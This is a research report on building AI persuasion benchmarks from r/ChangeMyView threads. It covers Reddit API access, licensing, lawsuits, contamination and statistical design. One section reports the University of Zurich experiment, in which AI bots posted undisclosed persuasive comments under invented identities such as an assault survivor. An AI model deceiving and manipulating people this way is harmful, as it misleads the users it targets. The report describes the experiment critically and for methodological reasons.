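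Any method of fetching threads from Reddit today will miss deleted text. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) found that other platforms' research APIs leave out posts that users have deleted or moderators have removed. Even the corpus of Tan and colleagues, collected about a decade ago, has such gaps. *I understand your perspective* dropped 475 of its 20,626 posts (2.3%) and 66,783 of its 1,260,266 comments (5.3%) because their text was missing, deleted or no longer than two words, or because the post or comment they belonged to was gone.

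Missing comments can change the correct answers in a persuasion benchmark. If the OP has deleted the comment that awarded a delta, a program that looks only for the OP's Δ will count the winning reply as a failure. DeltaBot's confirmation may still be there, so the program should check for both. If the winning reply is missing, the thread is useless for a prediction test, and the human baseline for a writing test loses its strongest reply.

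An ethics board will mainly ask what could happen to the people who wrote the threads. They posted in public under pseudonyms, but some discuss their health, politics or family, and anyone can find the author by searching for an exact sentence. A journal may also ask whether the researchers had a right to the data. Researchers have the strongest case if they used the official API or the researcher programme. Those who use the torrent files can cite years of published work based on Pushshift, but Reddit has not given them permission. The University of Bath summary warns that collecting data outside official channels puts researchers in a legal grey area and probably breaks the platforms' terms.

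### What 10,000 threads would cost

TechTarget's *Reddit pricing API charge explained* gives the 2023 rates. Access is free for an app that identifies itself through OAuth, a standard login method for programs, and makes fewer than 100 requests a minute. Without OAuth the limit is 10 a minute. Apps above the limit pay $0.24 per 1,000 requests. In *Reddit API Pricing 2026*, Bundzylo (2026), who writes for a company that sells social media data, found no newer rate as of November 2026. Bundzylo adds that the free tier is now only for approved non-commercial use.

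Suppose a builder wants 10,000 threads and allows five requests for each, one for the post and the first part of the discussion and four for the branches that Reddit leaves out of the first answer:

- 10,000 × 5 = 50,000 requests
- 50 × $0.24 = $12
- 50,000 / 100 = 500 minutes, or 8 hours and 20 minutes

Downloading 10,000 threads at Reddit's paid rate would cost less than £12, the hourly wage of the crowdworkers in *I understand your perspective*. Downloading them on the free tier would take a little over eight hours, or about three and a half days without OAuth.

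Only a small share of these threads would be suitable. Chen and colleagues needed posts with at least one direct reply that earned a delta without further discussion, and found 2,262. If they started from all 20,626 posts in the Tan corpus, about 11% qualified. At that rate, 10,000 threads would yield about 1,100 usable ones, and getting 2,600 would require about 24,000. Collecting that many would cost only $29 and take 20 hours.

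Price is therefore not a barrier for a benchmark of this size. It was a barrier for the popular reading apps that made millions of requests a day, and their users led the protests of June 2023. Benchmark builders face three other problems, and the age of the threads determines which matters most.

For threads up to the end of 2022, the main question is whether the builder may use the files, which are free and cover nearly all of the forum's first decade. For newer threads, Reddit's permission matters most, because a group can't use the $0.24 rate without a key, and a key covers only the use that Reddit approved. Even with a key, the builder can't use the API to list all the threads from a past month such as March 2024. The builder would have to get the thread identifiers from Arctic Shift or a similar source and then fetch the text through the API, so the choice of threads would still depend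 on an archive that Reddit has not authorized.

The closure also affects rehydration, in which a second team uses the API to rebuild a dataset from a published list of identifiers. After March 2027, only teams with an agreement will be able to do this.

### What the closures did to research

*Post-Post-API Age* (2025) combines a survey with interviews of 19 researchers about getting data from social media platforms. They described complicated applications, difficulty getting credentials, and APIs that were hard to use. The paper concludes that these obstacles have widened existing gaps between institutions, regions and levels of funding. It covers access under the European Union's Digital Services Act, so it is evidence about platforms in general more than about Reddit. The Act requires only services that the EU has designated as very large to give researchers data, so a benchmark builder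 hoping to use it would first need to check whether Reddit is designated.

*Navigating the Post-API Dilemma* (2024) tested whether researchers could collect posts through Google's results, since search engines still had access to Reddit. The paper compared those results with full data from Reddit and Twitter and found that they favoured popular posts, left out many political and vulgar ones, were more positive in tone, and missed whole topics. Much of r/ChangeMyView is political, so a sample found through Google would probably contain too few political threads and too many with a large audience, where an OP has more challengers to choose from. Google may still be useful for finding a particular thread, but it is unsuitable for choosing which threads go into a benchmark.

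Davidson and colleagues argue that the 2023 changes threaten open science because others can't check a study without its data. One of them, Joanne Hinds, told the University of Bath that the changes were pushing researchers to abandon projects or consider gathering data outside official means. Her warning is informed and seems plausible, but the summary gives no count of abandoned projects. None of these three papers measures what happened to research on r/ChangeMyView.

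### Which threads recent papers use

Most recent papers use threads much older than the newest ones that are still easy to get, so lost access is probably not the main reason that researchers rely on old threads. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) uses the Tan corpus to study whether replies that tell a story are more persuasive. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses the same corpus to compare the values that OPs and challengers express. For *Change My Frame*, Martínez Peguero and Watanabe (2024) built a newer collection to train models that restate a view from another perspective.

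| Paper | Threads from | Material used | Contamination raised where the data is described? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpretable Feature Discovery* (2026) | Tan corpus, 2013 to 2015 | 1,600 exchanges | Tests for recall of outcomes |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | Tan corpus, 2013 to 2015 | 3,016 pairs of replies | No |
| *Change My View?* (2026) | Part of the Tan corpus | 3,051 posts and 293,297 comments | No |
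| Nabhani and colleagues (2026) | Tan corpus, 2013 to 2015 | 20,436 posts, with 620 texts labelled by hand | No |
| Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026) | Tan corpus, January 2013 to May 2015 | 10,181 posts | No |
| *I understand your perspective* (2025) | Tan corpus, 2013 to 2015 | 13,504 posts on social and political topics | No, but it notes that the replies predate language models |
| Martínez Peguero and Watanabe (2024) | Own collection, 2015 to 2022 | 32,306 posts paired with winning replies | No |

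Also in 2026, Bhargava and colleagues took their discussions from Webis-CMV-20. These papers show that researchers still regularly use the old corpora, although the papers are not a systematic sample.

Contamination matters more for Chen and colleagues and for *Change My View?*, which score models directly against the old deltas, than for Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh. In Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh's study, GPT-4o-mini labels the values in each comment and doesn't predict the delta. If the model had memorized the outcome, that could influence its labels, but the low recall found in prediction tests makes a large effect unlikely.

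*Change My Frame* is the best evidence that lost access doesn't explain the preference for threads from 2013 to 2015. Its dataset has 255,287 posts, over twelve times as many as the Tan corpus, and about 11.5 million comments. The paper dates the start of the data to early 2012, before the forum opened, which must be a mistake or refer to a few stray records. The data run to the end of 2022, as does the first torrent collection, which is a likely source. Other researchers could have obtained similar data.

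Martínez Peguero and Watanabe had to remove moderators' posts and deleted text, find the replies to which DeltaBot had assigned a delta, and check that the delta came from the original poster (OP). They relied on a label that marks posts where the OP gave a delta. The label appears only from 2015 on, so they left out everything earlier. The Tan corpus comes with outcomes already matched to replies.

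Another reason to stay with the older corpus is that researchers can compare their results with earlier work. *I understand your perspective* kept only social and political posts so that its results could be compared with those of an earlier study of the forum. A new prediction method is easier to judge when others have already published accuracies on the same pairs.

The same paper uses only posts and comments from before 2016, partly because the researchers could be certain that no language model had written any of them. Nobody can be as sure about a thread from 2025, and a human baseline that includes machine-written replies no longer measures how persuasive people are.

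Using threads from 2022 instead of 2015 would also do little to reduce contamination, because both years predate the training cutoffs of current models. It would only avoid threads whose winning arguments appear in the published pair files. Threads posted after those cutoffs are hard to access.

Convenience and comparability therefore seem to explain most of the preference for 2015 over 2022, while lost access better explains why no paper in the table uses a thread from after 2022. Lost access may not be the whole explanation, since Arctic Shift has offered newer threads and a group with a key could have fetched their text for a few dollars. Some researchers may have decided against using an unauthorized archive, some may not have known about it, and others may not have considered contamination a problem for their question. Nothing in the papers' descriptions of their data suggests that researchers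 tried to get newer threads and failed.

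## Licences, lawsuits and the unequal position of developers and outside researchers

Google and OpenAI have licensed the recent threads that outside researchers find hardest to get, and Reddit has sued companies that allegedly took its text without a licence. The licences make it more likely that these two developers' models were trained on a given thread. The lawsuits give some idea of the legal risk a university would take by scraping threads for a test.

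### What Reddit sells to AI developers

Reddit had signed its first large AI licences by February 2024, shortly before it listed on the stock exchange. According to 404 Media, Reddit valued its data-licensing contracts at no less than $203 million over two to three years in its listing documents. The same article cites a Reuters report that Google would pay $60 million a year to train its models on Reddit's content. Of the two figures, only the $203 million comes from Reddit itself. If that total includes Google's contract, Google accounts for more than half of it.

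OpenAI's agreement followed in May 2024, too late to be included in the total. The companies announced no price. They said the agreement gave OpenAI access to Reddit's Data API, which supplies structured posts and comments in real time. Three months earlier, Robison (2024) had pointed out in Fortune that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, held 8.7% of Reddit, and wondered whether this might help OpenAI get a deal. The stake doesn't show that OpenAI got better terms than anyone else would have.

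Both agreements cover model training and related products, according to Asianet Newsable's *RDDT Stock Drops As Soft Q4 Revenue Guidance, Search Traffic Decline*. Google can also show Reddit content in its search results. Reddit alleges in court that Google's contract restricts some uses and requires Google to protect the content from unauthorized access. The full contracts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether a licensee may build tests from the threads or how quickly it must remove text that a user deletes.

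Reddit reports licensing income under "other revenue", which covers everything except advertising. Reddit's *3. Revenue* (2026), a note to its annual accounts, shows other revenue rising from $15.2 million in 2023 to $114.7 million in 2024 and $140.0 million in 2025, about 6% of that year's total revenue. At the end of 2025, Reddit still expected $143.7 million from long-term contracts, mostly for licensing, with $118.9 million due in 2026 and $24.8 million in 2027. The 2027 sum equals about two and a half months at the 2026 rate, so most of these contracts, by value, seem to end by early 2027 unless Reddit renews them.

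Income in 2026 has exceeded that schedule. Reddit (2026) told investors that other revenue was $43 million in the second quarter, and it reached $48 million in the third. The long-term contracts account for about $30 million a quarter. Paid subscriptions and short contracts explain part of the gap, but other revenue totalled less than $4 million a quarter in 2023, so Reddit has probably also signed new licences or enlarged old ones. These figures don't show which customers are paying more.

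### The suit against Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco Superior Court on 4 June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had copied Reddit's content to train its AI model Claude. According to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* (2026), Reddit made five claims under state law:

- breach of contract, because Reddit's user agreement restricts scraping;
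- interference with contract, because the copying allegedly undermined privacy rights that Reddit gives its users by contract;
- trespass to chattels, a claim about interfering with someone's property, in this case Reddit's servers;
- unjust enrichment;
- unfair competition.

None of these is a copyright claim, and Reddit's users own most of the copyright in the threads they write. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, the lawyer Vivek Jayaram suggests that Reddit is avoiding a pure copyright case because copyright claims are harder to prove.

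Anthropic argues that Reddit's state-law claims are really copyright claims. If that is right, they fail, because federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that protect the same rights. Anthropic would also prefer a copyright case because fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission, is a defence to copyright claims but not to contract claims.

Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025. In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court, finding that each claim involved something beyond copying, such as a broken agreement or a burden on Reddit's servers. Her order treats parts of Reddit's account as established, including that the user agreement binds Anthropic. But *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) points out that these statements rest on allegations that Anthropic has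 not yet had to answer. Anthropic's lawyer called the contract theory "an allegation of a bargain", though he agreed at the hearing that the user agreement allows bots on the site but prohibits scraping.

The two sides then argued about preemption again in the state court, for nearly two hours in August 2026 (Daily Journal, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing*, 2026). In September, a San Francisco judge largely refused to dismiss the case (Berg, *Anthropic Can't Shake Reddit's AI Content-Scraping Suit*, 2026). National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026) gives more detail, although it wrongly places the ruling in federal court. Reddit can proceed with its claims for breach of contract, interference and unfair competition, but must amend the other two to keep them. The court hasn't decided whether Anthropic did what Reddit alleges.

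The judge also relied on an answer from Claude saying that it didn't know whether Reddit user data scraped for training had been deleted. This helped Reddit because a plaintiff at this stage only has to make adequate allegations. But such an answer is very weak evidence about training data. A language model has no list of its training documents to consult, so a benchmark builder can't find out whether a model was trained on a thread by asking it.

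The rulings so far don't show whether Claude's training data is likely to include r/ChangeMyView threads. If the case goes to trial, Anthropic might have to disclose which Reddit pages it collected, which would give outsiders better evidence to judge by.

### The suit against Perplexity and the scraping firms

Reddit filed its second suit in federal court in New York on 22 October 2025. It sued Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, and SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, which provide scraping or proxy services. Hobbs and Lucas (2025), in *The Future Of Gen AI Training Amid Reddit Data Scraping Suit*, note that the claims are about how the defendants allegedly obtained the data, whereas many other suits against AI companies are about copyright infringement and fair use.

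Reddit alleges that the text came from Google's results pages. Google protects those pages with SearchGuard, which uses CAPTCHAs and other checks to keep out automated visitors. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, forbids getting around a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted works. Reddit claims that SerpApi's tool got past SearchGuard by imitating human visitors, and that Perplexity used the tool to collect passages from Reddit for its answers.

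SerpApi replied that Reddit doesn't own the copyright in most of its users' posts and that the barrier belongs to Google (Weld, *Web Scraper Seeks Toss Of Reddit Copyright Claims*, 2026). Perplexity argues in its defence that the law doesn't punish a company for merely buying scraped data (Bloomberg Law, *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims*, 2026).

Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the DMCA case continue, MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported on 31 July. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains the reasoning. SearchGuard can count as an access control even though people can read the same pages freely, much as a lock with facial recognition opens for residents but not for strangers. Reddit can sue because the law protects anyone injured by the circumvention, and because Reddit holds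 the copyright in tens of thousands of its own posts and comments. Perplexity could also be liable because it allegedly ran the searches.

The New York judge dismissed a separate DMCA claim about tools for copying. He also dismissed Reddit's claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment as preempted. Two months later, a similar unfair competition claim survived in San Francisco, perhaps because that case centres on a broken user agreement. The New York suit was still running in about November 2026, when Perplexity gave up trying to hire Proskauer Rose, a law firm that had previously represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

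Other courts have read the DMCA more narrowly. Sookman (2025) reports that in December 2025 a New York judge held that OpenAI had not broken the DMCA's circumvention rules by ignoring robots.txt, a file site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away. A California judge dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi over SearchGuard but allowed Google to refile. Engelmayer distinguished that case from Reddit's because Reddit had described the terms of its licence with Google, while Google had given no such detail about its own licences.

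### What this means for a university that scrapes threads

No university is a defendant in either suit, and no court has ruled on the facts in either. The suits still suggest which parts of a plan to collect threads carry the most risk.

A university that scraped r/ChangeMyView against Reddit's terms could face the same contract claim as Anthropic, and a research purpose wouldn't defeat it, because fair use is not a defence to breach of contract. The purpose could still help, since Crowell & Moring describe the clause at issue as a restriction on scraping for commercial use, and Reddit would find it hard to show that it lost a licence fee because a laboratory copied 24,000 threads. The claim is easier to prove if the researchers have a Reddit account, since anyone who opens one has accepted the terms. Stopping when Reddit objects also matters. In the interference claim against Anthropic,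 the judge gave weight to the allegation that the company kept scraping after Reddit told it that it didn't have permission.

Most of the people who could sue for copyright infringement are the forum's users. The case for fair use is reasonable when someone copies threads to run a test in private, and weaker when they publish thousands of complete posts. EU law explicitly allows research organisations to copy text for computational analysis if they have lawful access to it, and a contract can't remove that right. The UK has a similar rule for non-commercial research. Reddit could still argue that someone who scrapes against its terms doesn't have lawful access.

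The DMCA risk depends on how the scraping program works. A program that reads the pages Reddit serves and stops when Reddit blocks it has circumvented very little. One that solves CAPTCHAs, or switches between proxy addresses to get past a block, is much closer to what Reddit alleges against SerpApi. Hiring a scraping service wouldn't necessarily remove the risk if the researchers send it the queries themselves, as Perplexity allegedly did. Downloading the old Pushshift files by torrent doesn't involve getting past a block or CAPTCHA, so the main questions are contract and copyright.

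### Reddit's reasons and the replies to them

Reddit's best reason for restricting copies is that they can preserve comments users have deleted. Engelmayer accepted as plausible that such copying harms Reddit's reputation, because people write more candidly about subjects such as addiction or mental health if they can later delete what they wrote. A benchmark file that keeps deleted r/ChangeMyView comments is a copy of this kind. A licence only partly solves the problem, because the licensee can remove a comment from its stored data but can't easily remove what an existing model has learned from it.

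Reddit also has a commercial reason to restrict researchers' access. The New York court found it plausible that SerpApi's tool had removed Perplexity's incentive to buy a licence. Reddit loses little if any revenue when a research team collects a few thousand threads, but if the team publishes them, AI developers can download them too. Academics used Pushshift's files for years, and developers trained models on the same files without paying Reddit.

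The third reason is misuse, and the best-known case took place on r/ChangeMyView. A University of Zurich team secretly used AI bots to post more than a thousand comments there, some under invented identities such as a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counselor. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* first reported the experiment in April 2025, and Reddit responded with "formal legal demands" against the researchers.

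The Zurich experiment is a weak argument for closing the archives, though. The harm came from posting under false identities, which one of the forum's moderators says Reddit's rules already prohibited. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the same moderator contrasts the experiment with OpenAI's persuasion test, which didn't experiment on people without their consent. Tests on archived threads avoid what made the Zurich study objectionable, and limits on archives make them harder to run.

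Some of Reddit's critics argue that it doesn't own what its users post. In Bloomberg's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*, an Oxylabs executive says no company should claim ownership of public data that doesn't belong to it, and SerpApi's founder objects that Reddit now wants to make money from what people posted freely. Both companies sell scraping services, so they have an interest in the outcome. Their point about copyright is largely correct, but it doesn't address the concern about deletion, because a scraper has no more right to a withdrawn comment than Reddit does.

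Masnick (2026) argues in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* that when companies put up barriers to make AI developers pay, they lock everyone else out too. Davidson and colleagues' objection that nobody can check a study without its data is an example of this problem. Reddit's researcher programme could meet much of that objection, and still protect deleted text, by giving researchers small sets of threads on condition that they remove any text later deleted from Reddit.

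### What a licensee can do that an outsider cannot

A licensed developer can train on threads from one month and test on threads from the next, if its contract allows this. For separate reasons, an outside evaluator may have no recent threads and usually has no list of the threads in the model's training data.

| | Licensed developer | Developer without a licence | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
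| Recent threads in bulk, with Reddit's consent | Yes | No | With an existing API key until early 2027, then only by agreement |
| Can search the model's training data | Yes, for its own models | Yes, for its own models | Only if the developer publishes the data |
| Can keep chosen threads out of training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has token probabilities for membership tests | Yes, for its own models | Yes, for its own models | Mainly for open models |

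Only the advantage in the first row depends on a licence. The others come from having built the model, so Anthropic has them for Claude just as OpenAI does for o3-mini. Anyone can download old threads, so for a benchmark made from them, a search of the developer's training data would help an outside evaluator more than a Reddit licence would.

OpenAI told TechCrunch that its ChangeMyView test was unrelated to its Reddit deal and that it had no plans to release the test. (Kowatek's *OpenAI used this subreddit to test AI persuasion* reprints the TechCrunch article.) The moderator who spoke to Retraction Watch described the source as "a downloaded copy" of the forum's data. It isn't clear how the moderator knew this, but the description fits OpenAI's statement. If both are right, OpenAI may have used old files that any university could have obtained, and its licence gave it no advantage in building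 this test.

OpenAI's statement covers only where the test items came from, not whether the tested models had trained on the same threads. OpenAI has a good reason not to release the test, since published threads and human replies could end up in the training data of later models. But without it, outsiders can't find out how old the threads are, whether the human replies had won deltas, or how another company's model would score on the same items.

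### Why a licence makes recent threads less safe

Suppose a benchmark uses a thread from March 2026. A model with a training cutoff in January 2026 can't have trained on it, whether or not its developer has a licence. If the developer then releases a second model with a September cutoff, a licence could have given it the thread within days, with the replies in order and the delta attached to the winning one. A developer without a licence would have had to get around Reddit's blocks or use someone else's copy, and might have ended up with only part of the thread.

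The same thread can therefore be a fair test for one company's model and a doubtful one for another's, even if the two models have the same cutoff. This matters most when a benchmark compares developers or tracks progress over time. If OpenAI's score rose between two models and Anthropic's did not, one possible reason would be that OpenAI's second model had trained on the test threads. An evaluator should treat a thread as unseen only for models whose cutoff comes before it, and should be especially doubtful about a licensee's models with later cutoffs.

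A licence doesn't prove exposure, but it does remove one of the main reasons for thinking that a recent thread never reached the developer.

Reddit's plan to require a login for most of its content is likely to widen this difference. The company plans to start with tests in selected markets outside the United States in late 2026, and it gives protecting its data as one reason for the change. According to *Reddit-Aktie bricht ein* (2026), Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told investors that Google was crawling the site as intensively as ever. If the login requirement spreads, public web crawls will contain fewer new threads. Models from developers without a licence would then be less likely to have trained on those threads, while Google and OpenAI could continue to receive them until their contracts end.

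## Building a test from threads the model has not seen

A benchmark built from threads that began after a model's release avoids most of the uncertainty about whether the model is recalling threads from its training data. But these newer threads are fewer, harder to collect, and different from old threads in ways that also affect scores.

### Choosing and freezing the threads

1. List the exact version of every model in the test, with its stated training cutoff and release date. A developer can update a model without changing its name, so use dated versions where they exist.
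2. Take threads that began after the latest release date on the list. A stated cutoff may cover only the main body of training text, and developers can add newer material in later training. If this leaves too few threads, a margin of several months after the latest cutoff is a weaker substitute.
3. Turn off web search. For a system that can't work without browsing, such as deep research, no public thread is safe, and blocking Reddit's own pages still leaves copies elsewhere.
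4. Copy every thread at the same age, for example 14 days after the post, so that each OP has had equally long to award a delta.
5. Fix the list of threads before any model answers them. A builder who drops "bad" threads after seeing the scores can produce almost any result.
6. Run a set of old threads at the same time, with the same prompts and raters. Mix the two sets and hide the dates, because raters may become stricter or more lenient over time.

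The fourth step matters because many posts soon disappear. In the University of Zurich's covert experiment on the forum, the AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts in about four months. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the team's own summary, reports that the researchers discarded more than half of these because the posts were later deleted, which left 478. A builder who collects threads a year late gets only the posts that are still up, and OPs who delete their posts may be easier or harder to persuade than those who don't.

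### A lower score on new threads can have several causes

Once both sets are scored, a drop on the new threads is not a reliable measure of how much memory had added to the old score. A study of film recommendations shows why. In *Large Language Models as Narrative-Driven Recommenders*, Eberhard, Ruprechter and Helic (2024) gave 38 models requests from the forum r/MovieSuggestions and compared the ten films each model recommended with those that Reddit users had suggested. The main test used 296 requests from November 2016 to July 2017, which the models could have seen in training. To check for this, they also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training cutoff was September 2021, on 236 requests from October 2021 to July 2024.

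Eberhard and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of the model's films that users had also suggested with the share of the users' suggestions that the model named. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.196 on the old requests (95% confidence interval 0.181 to 0.211) and 0.167 on the new ones (0.151 to 0.181). They reported no significant decline, and the two intervals overlap by 0.0005.

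But two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant. The widths of these intervals imply a standard error of about 0.011 for the difference, so the drop is about 2.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a drop or rise that large less than once in a hundred tests.

The drop is therefore probably real, but memory is only one possible cause. Crowdworkers identified the films in the old threads, while GPT-4o identified them in the new ones. The new requests also had to pass different filters, and they attracted more suggestions, which lowered the highest possible F1 from 0.57 to 0.54. If scores fall in proportion to that maximum, the lower maximum accounts for about a third of the drop. Eberhard and colleagues suggest that scores also fell because some of the best answers to the new requests were films released after the model's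 cutoff.

A comparison of old and new ChangeMyView threads would have similar problems. Topics follow the news, people join and leave the forum, and moderators change what they allow. Any of these can make the human replies stronger or weaker, which would change the model's score even if it had never seen any of the threads.

### Two models with different cutoffs

A change in topics or users affects every model that answers the threads, whereas exposure affects only models that trained on them. Comparing two models with different training cutoffs, a method called difference-in-differences, can therefore separate the two causes.

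In the example below, model A has a cutoff of January 2025 and came out in April 2025. Model B has a cutoff of January 2026 and came out in April 2026. Each score is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the model's reply to a human's. All the scores are invented.

| | Threads from May to October 2025 | Threads from May to October 2026 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78% | 76% | 2 points |
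| Model B | 86% | 79% | 7 points |

Model A can't have seen either set, so its 2-point drop must come from the threads (or from chance). Model B could have trained on the 2025 threads but not on the 2026 ones. If the change in threads also cost B 2 points, the rest of its drop is the estimated effect of exposure:

(86 − 79) − (78 − 76) = 5 points

Without exposure to the 2025 threads, B would have scored about 81% on them. It would still have beaten A by 3 points, the same margin as on the 2026 threads, so the comparison also shows that B is the better persuader. The 5 points are an average over all the 2025 threads. If only half of them were in B's training data, the effect on those would be about 10 points.

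Adding threads from 2013 to 2015 would show how well a published score on an old corpus predicts performance on new threads. It would not help isolate the effect, because both models could have trained on those threads.

The calculation assumes that the change in threads would have affected both models equally. The most obvious reason it might not is that B's training data includes news from 2025 that A's lacks, so B could argue better about those events without having seen any of the threads. The Zurich team used a filter that would help. Before replying to a post, they used a model with web search to check whether someone could answer it with only pre-2024 knowledge, because the earliest cutoff among their models was December 2023. For A and B, the filter would keep only posts that need no knowledge from after January 2025.

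Choosing two models from the same developer also helps, because they are more likely to differ only in ways that apply to both sets of threads. A builder can test this assumption by splitting the 2026 threads into May to July and August to October and repeating the calculation. Neither model has seen either half, so the result should be close to zero. If it is 4 points, the 5-point estimate isn't good evidence of exposure.

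### How many threads are enough

For two scores from separate groups of independent comparisons, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists.

| Scores to tell apart | Independent comparisons per group |
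|---|---|
| 85% and 75% | about 250 |
| 85% and 80% | about 900 |
| 85% and 82% | about 2,400 |

A difference-in-differences needs more threads, because all four scores contribute error. With 500 threads from each year and one comparison per model and thread, the 5-point effect in the example would have a 95% interval from −2 to 12. An 80% chance of detecting the effect would require about 2,000 threads from each year. Fewer are needed if the two models tend to win and lose on the same threads, and a correlation of 0.3 between their results would reduce the number to about 1,400.

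Extra ratings are a poor substitute for extra threads. Ten people who rate the same reply tend to agree, so the tenth rating adds little to the first nine. The number of independent ratings that a set is worth is roughly

total ratings / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of ratings per thread and ρ is the correlation between ratings of the same thread. Suppose a builder collects 3,000 ratings, as OpenAI does, but from only 300 threads. With ten ratings per thread and a ρ of 0.3, they are worth about 810 independent ratings, which is too few to tell 85% from 80% even if the second group is just as large.

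The persuasiveness percentile can hide the same problem. With 300 model replies and 300 human replies, there are 90,000 possible pairs, but they come from only 600 texts, so an interval calculated as if the pairs were independent would be far too narrow. A safer method is to resample whole threads many times, with all their replies and ratings, and see how much the score varies.

### Old arguments in new threads

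Choosing threads by date can't prevent soft contamination, because ChangeMyView users debate the same views repeatedly. Comparing A with B doesn't reveal it either, since both models could have trained on the older debates.

A builder can at least find out how often new posts repeat views from older ones. For each new post, a search by meaning can list the most similar older posts, and a person can judge whether the same argument would answer both. The benchmark can report separate scores for repeated and unfamiliar views. If a model does much better on the repeated ones, stock arguments may be the reason, although people who are tired of a topic may also write weaker replies.

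Removing all the repeated views would be a mistake if the score is meant to describe the forum. Most of the remaining posts might resemble the car-horn post, and a model's success with odd questions is weak evidence of how it would argue over taxes or immigration.

### Replies written by AI

In a recent thread, unlike one from before 2016, the "human" reply may come from a language model. Available estimates suggest that such replies are uncommon in discussion forums. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) searched for machine-written text in 51 Reddit forums, including r/ChangeMyView, from 2022 to 2024. Discussion forums had the lowest rates. The highest monthly share of comments in any of them was 1.28%, in r/politics, so the share in r/ChangeMyView was never higher than that. The estimate is deliberately cautious, because it counts only texts of at least 250 tokens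 that the detector flagged with very high confidence.

It could also be too low because Fast-DetectGPT may miss comments from some models. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used the same detector and found that it could reliably recognize only comments written by GPT-4o. The paper also used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare forums where people ask for information with other forums, and found that machine-written comments had fallen by 5.7% in the first group relative to the second. This is mildly reassuring, but the method can't detect a rise that affects both groups equally.

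More recently, Pangram, a company that sells AI detection, classified 98% of Reddit replies from April to June 2026 as human-written, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop*. AI text was more common in standalone posts. Across Reddit, Pangram judged 3% of texts of 50 to 250 words to be fully AI-generated, and 13% of longer ones. AI text may therefore be a bigger problem in the OP's statement of the view than in the replies.

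Even a small share of AI-written replies can affect scores if the benchmark uses only winning replies as its human baseline. In the Zurich experiment, generic AI replies reportedly earned a delta about 17% of the time, compared with 3% for human replies. If those rates hold and AI writes 2% of all replies, about 10% of winning replies would be AI-written. A model that beats human replies 80% of the time and other models' replies half the time would then score 77% instead of 80%. Old threads have no AI-written replies, so the model would score 3 points higher on them, and a builder could mistake that gap for contamination.

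Detectors can remove some of these replies, but they may also remove replies by people who write in a polished style, which would weaken the human baseline. La Cava and colleagues found that machine-written text often comes from a small share of users, so excluding accounts with several flagged comments may work better than judging each reply alone.

### The Zurich comments

The Zurich team's comments are easier to remove because they are publicly listed. Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive, which *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses. It contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts on 1,515 threads, posted between November 2024 and March 2025. This is more than the 1,061 posts in the team's summary, so a builder should use the archive to decide what to exclude. Dropping the entire thread is safest, because an OP who has just argued with an undisclosed AI may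 respond differently to the people who reply afterwards.

The experiment also provides some evidence about persuasion without recall. The accounts replied to live posts, usually after a random delay of about 15 minutes and never more than three hours. No model can have trained on a thread that new. The replies earned deltas at these rates:

| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
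| Tailored to the OP's inferred age, gender, politics and other traits | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| From a model fine-tuned on past winning replies | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human replies | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The model in the third row was deliberately trained on winning replies, the kind of text that contamination would supply, yet its replies earned deltas only about half as often as those in the other two rows. Such training evidently doesn't guarantee an advantage on new threads. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, though, because the fine-tuned model was a version of GPT-4o, while the other replies came from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

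These rates are all weak evidence. They come from a short summary of an unpublished study, and the AI had an advantage over most human challengers because another model picked the best of 16 drafts for every post. The study also excluded deleted posts, which may have changed the rates.

The experiment is not a model for others. According to the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the forum prohibits undisclosed AI, the moderators filed an ethics complaint, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

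### New threads don't stay new

The 2026 threads in the example are new to both A and B, but may not be new to a model with a training cutoff in early 2027. To test that model, the builder needs a set of newer threads, which may be hard to get once Reddit has closed public API access.

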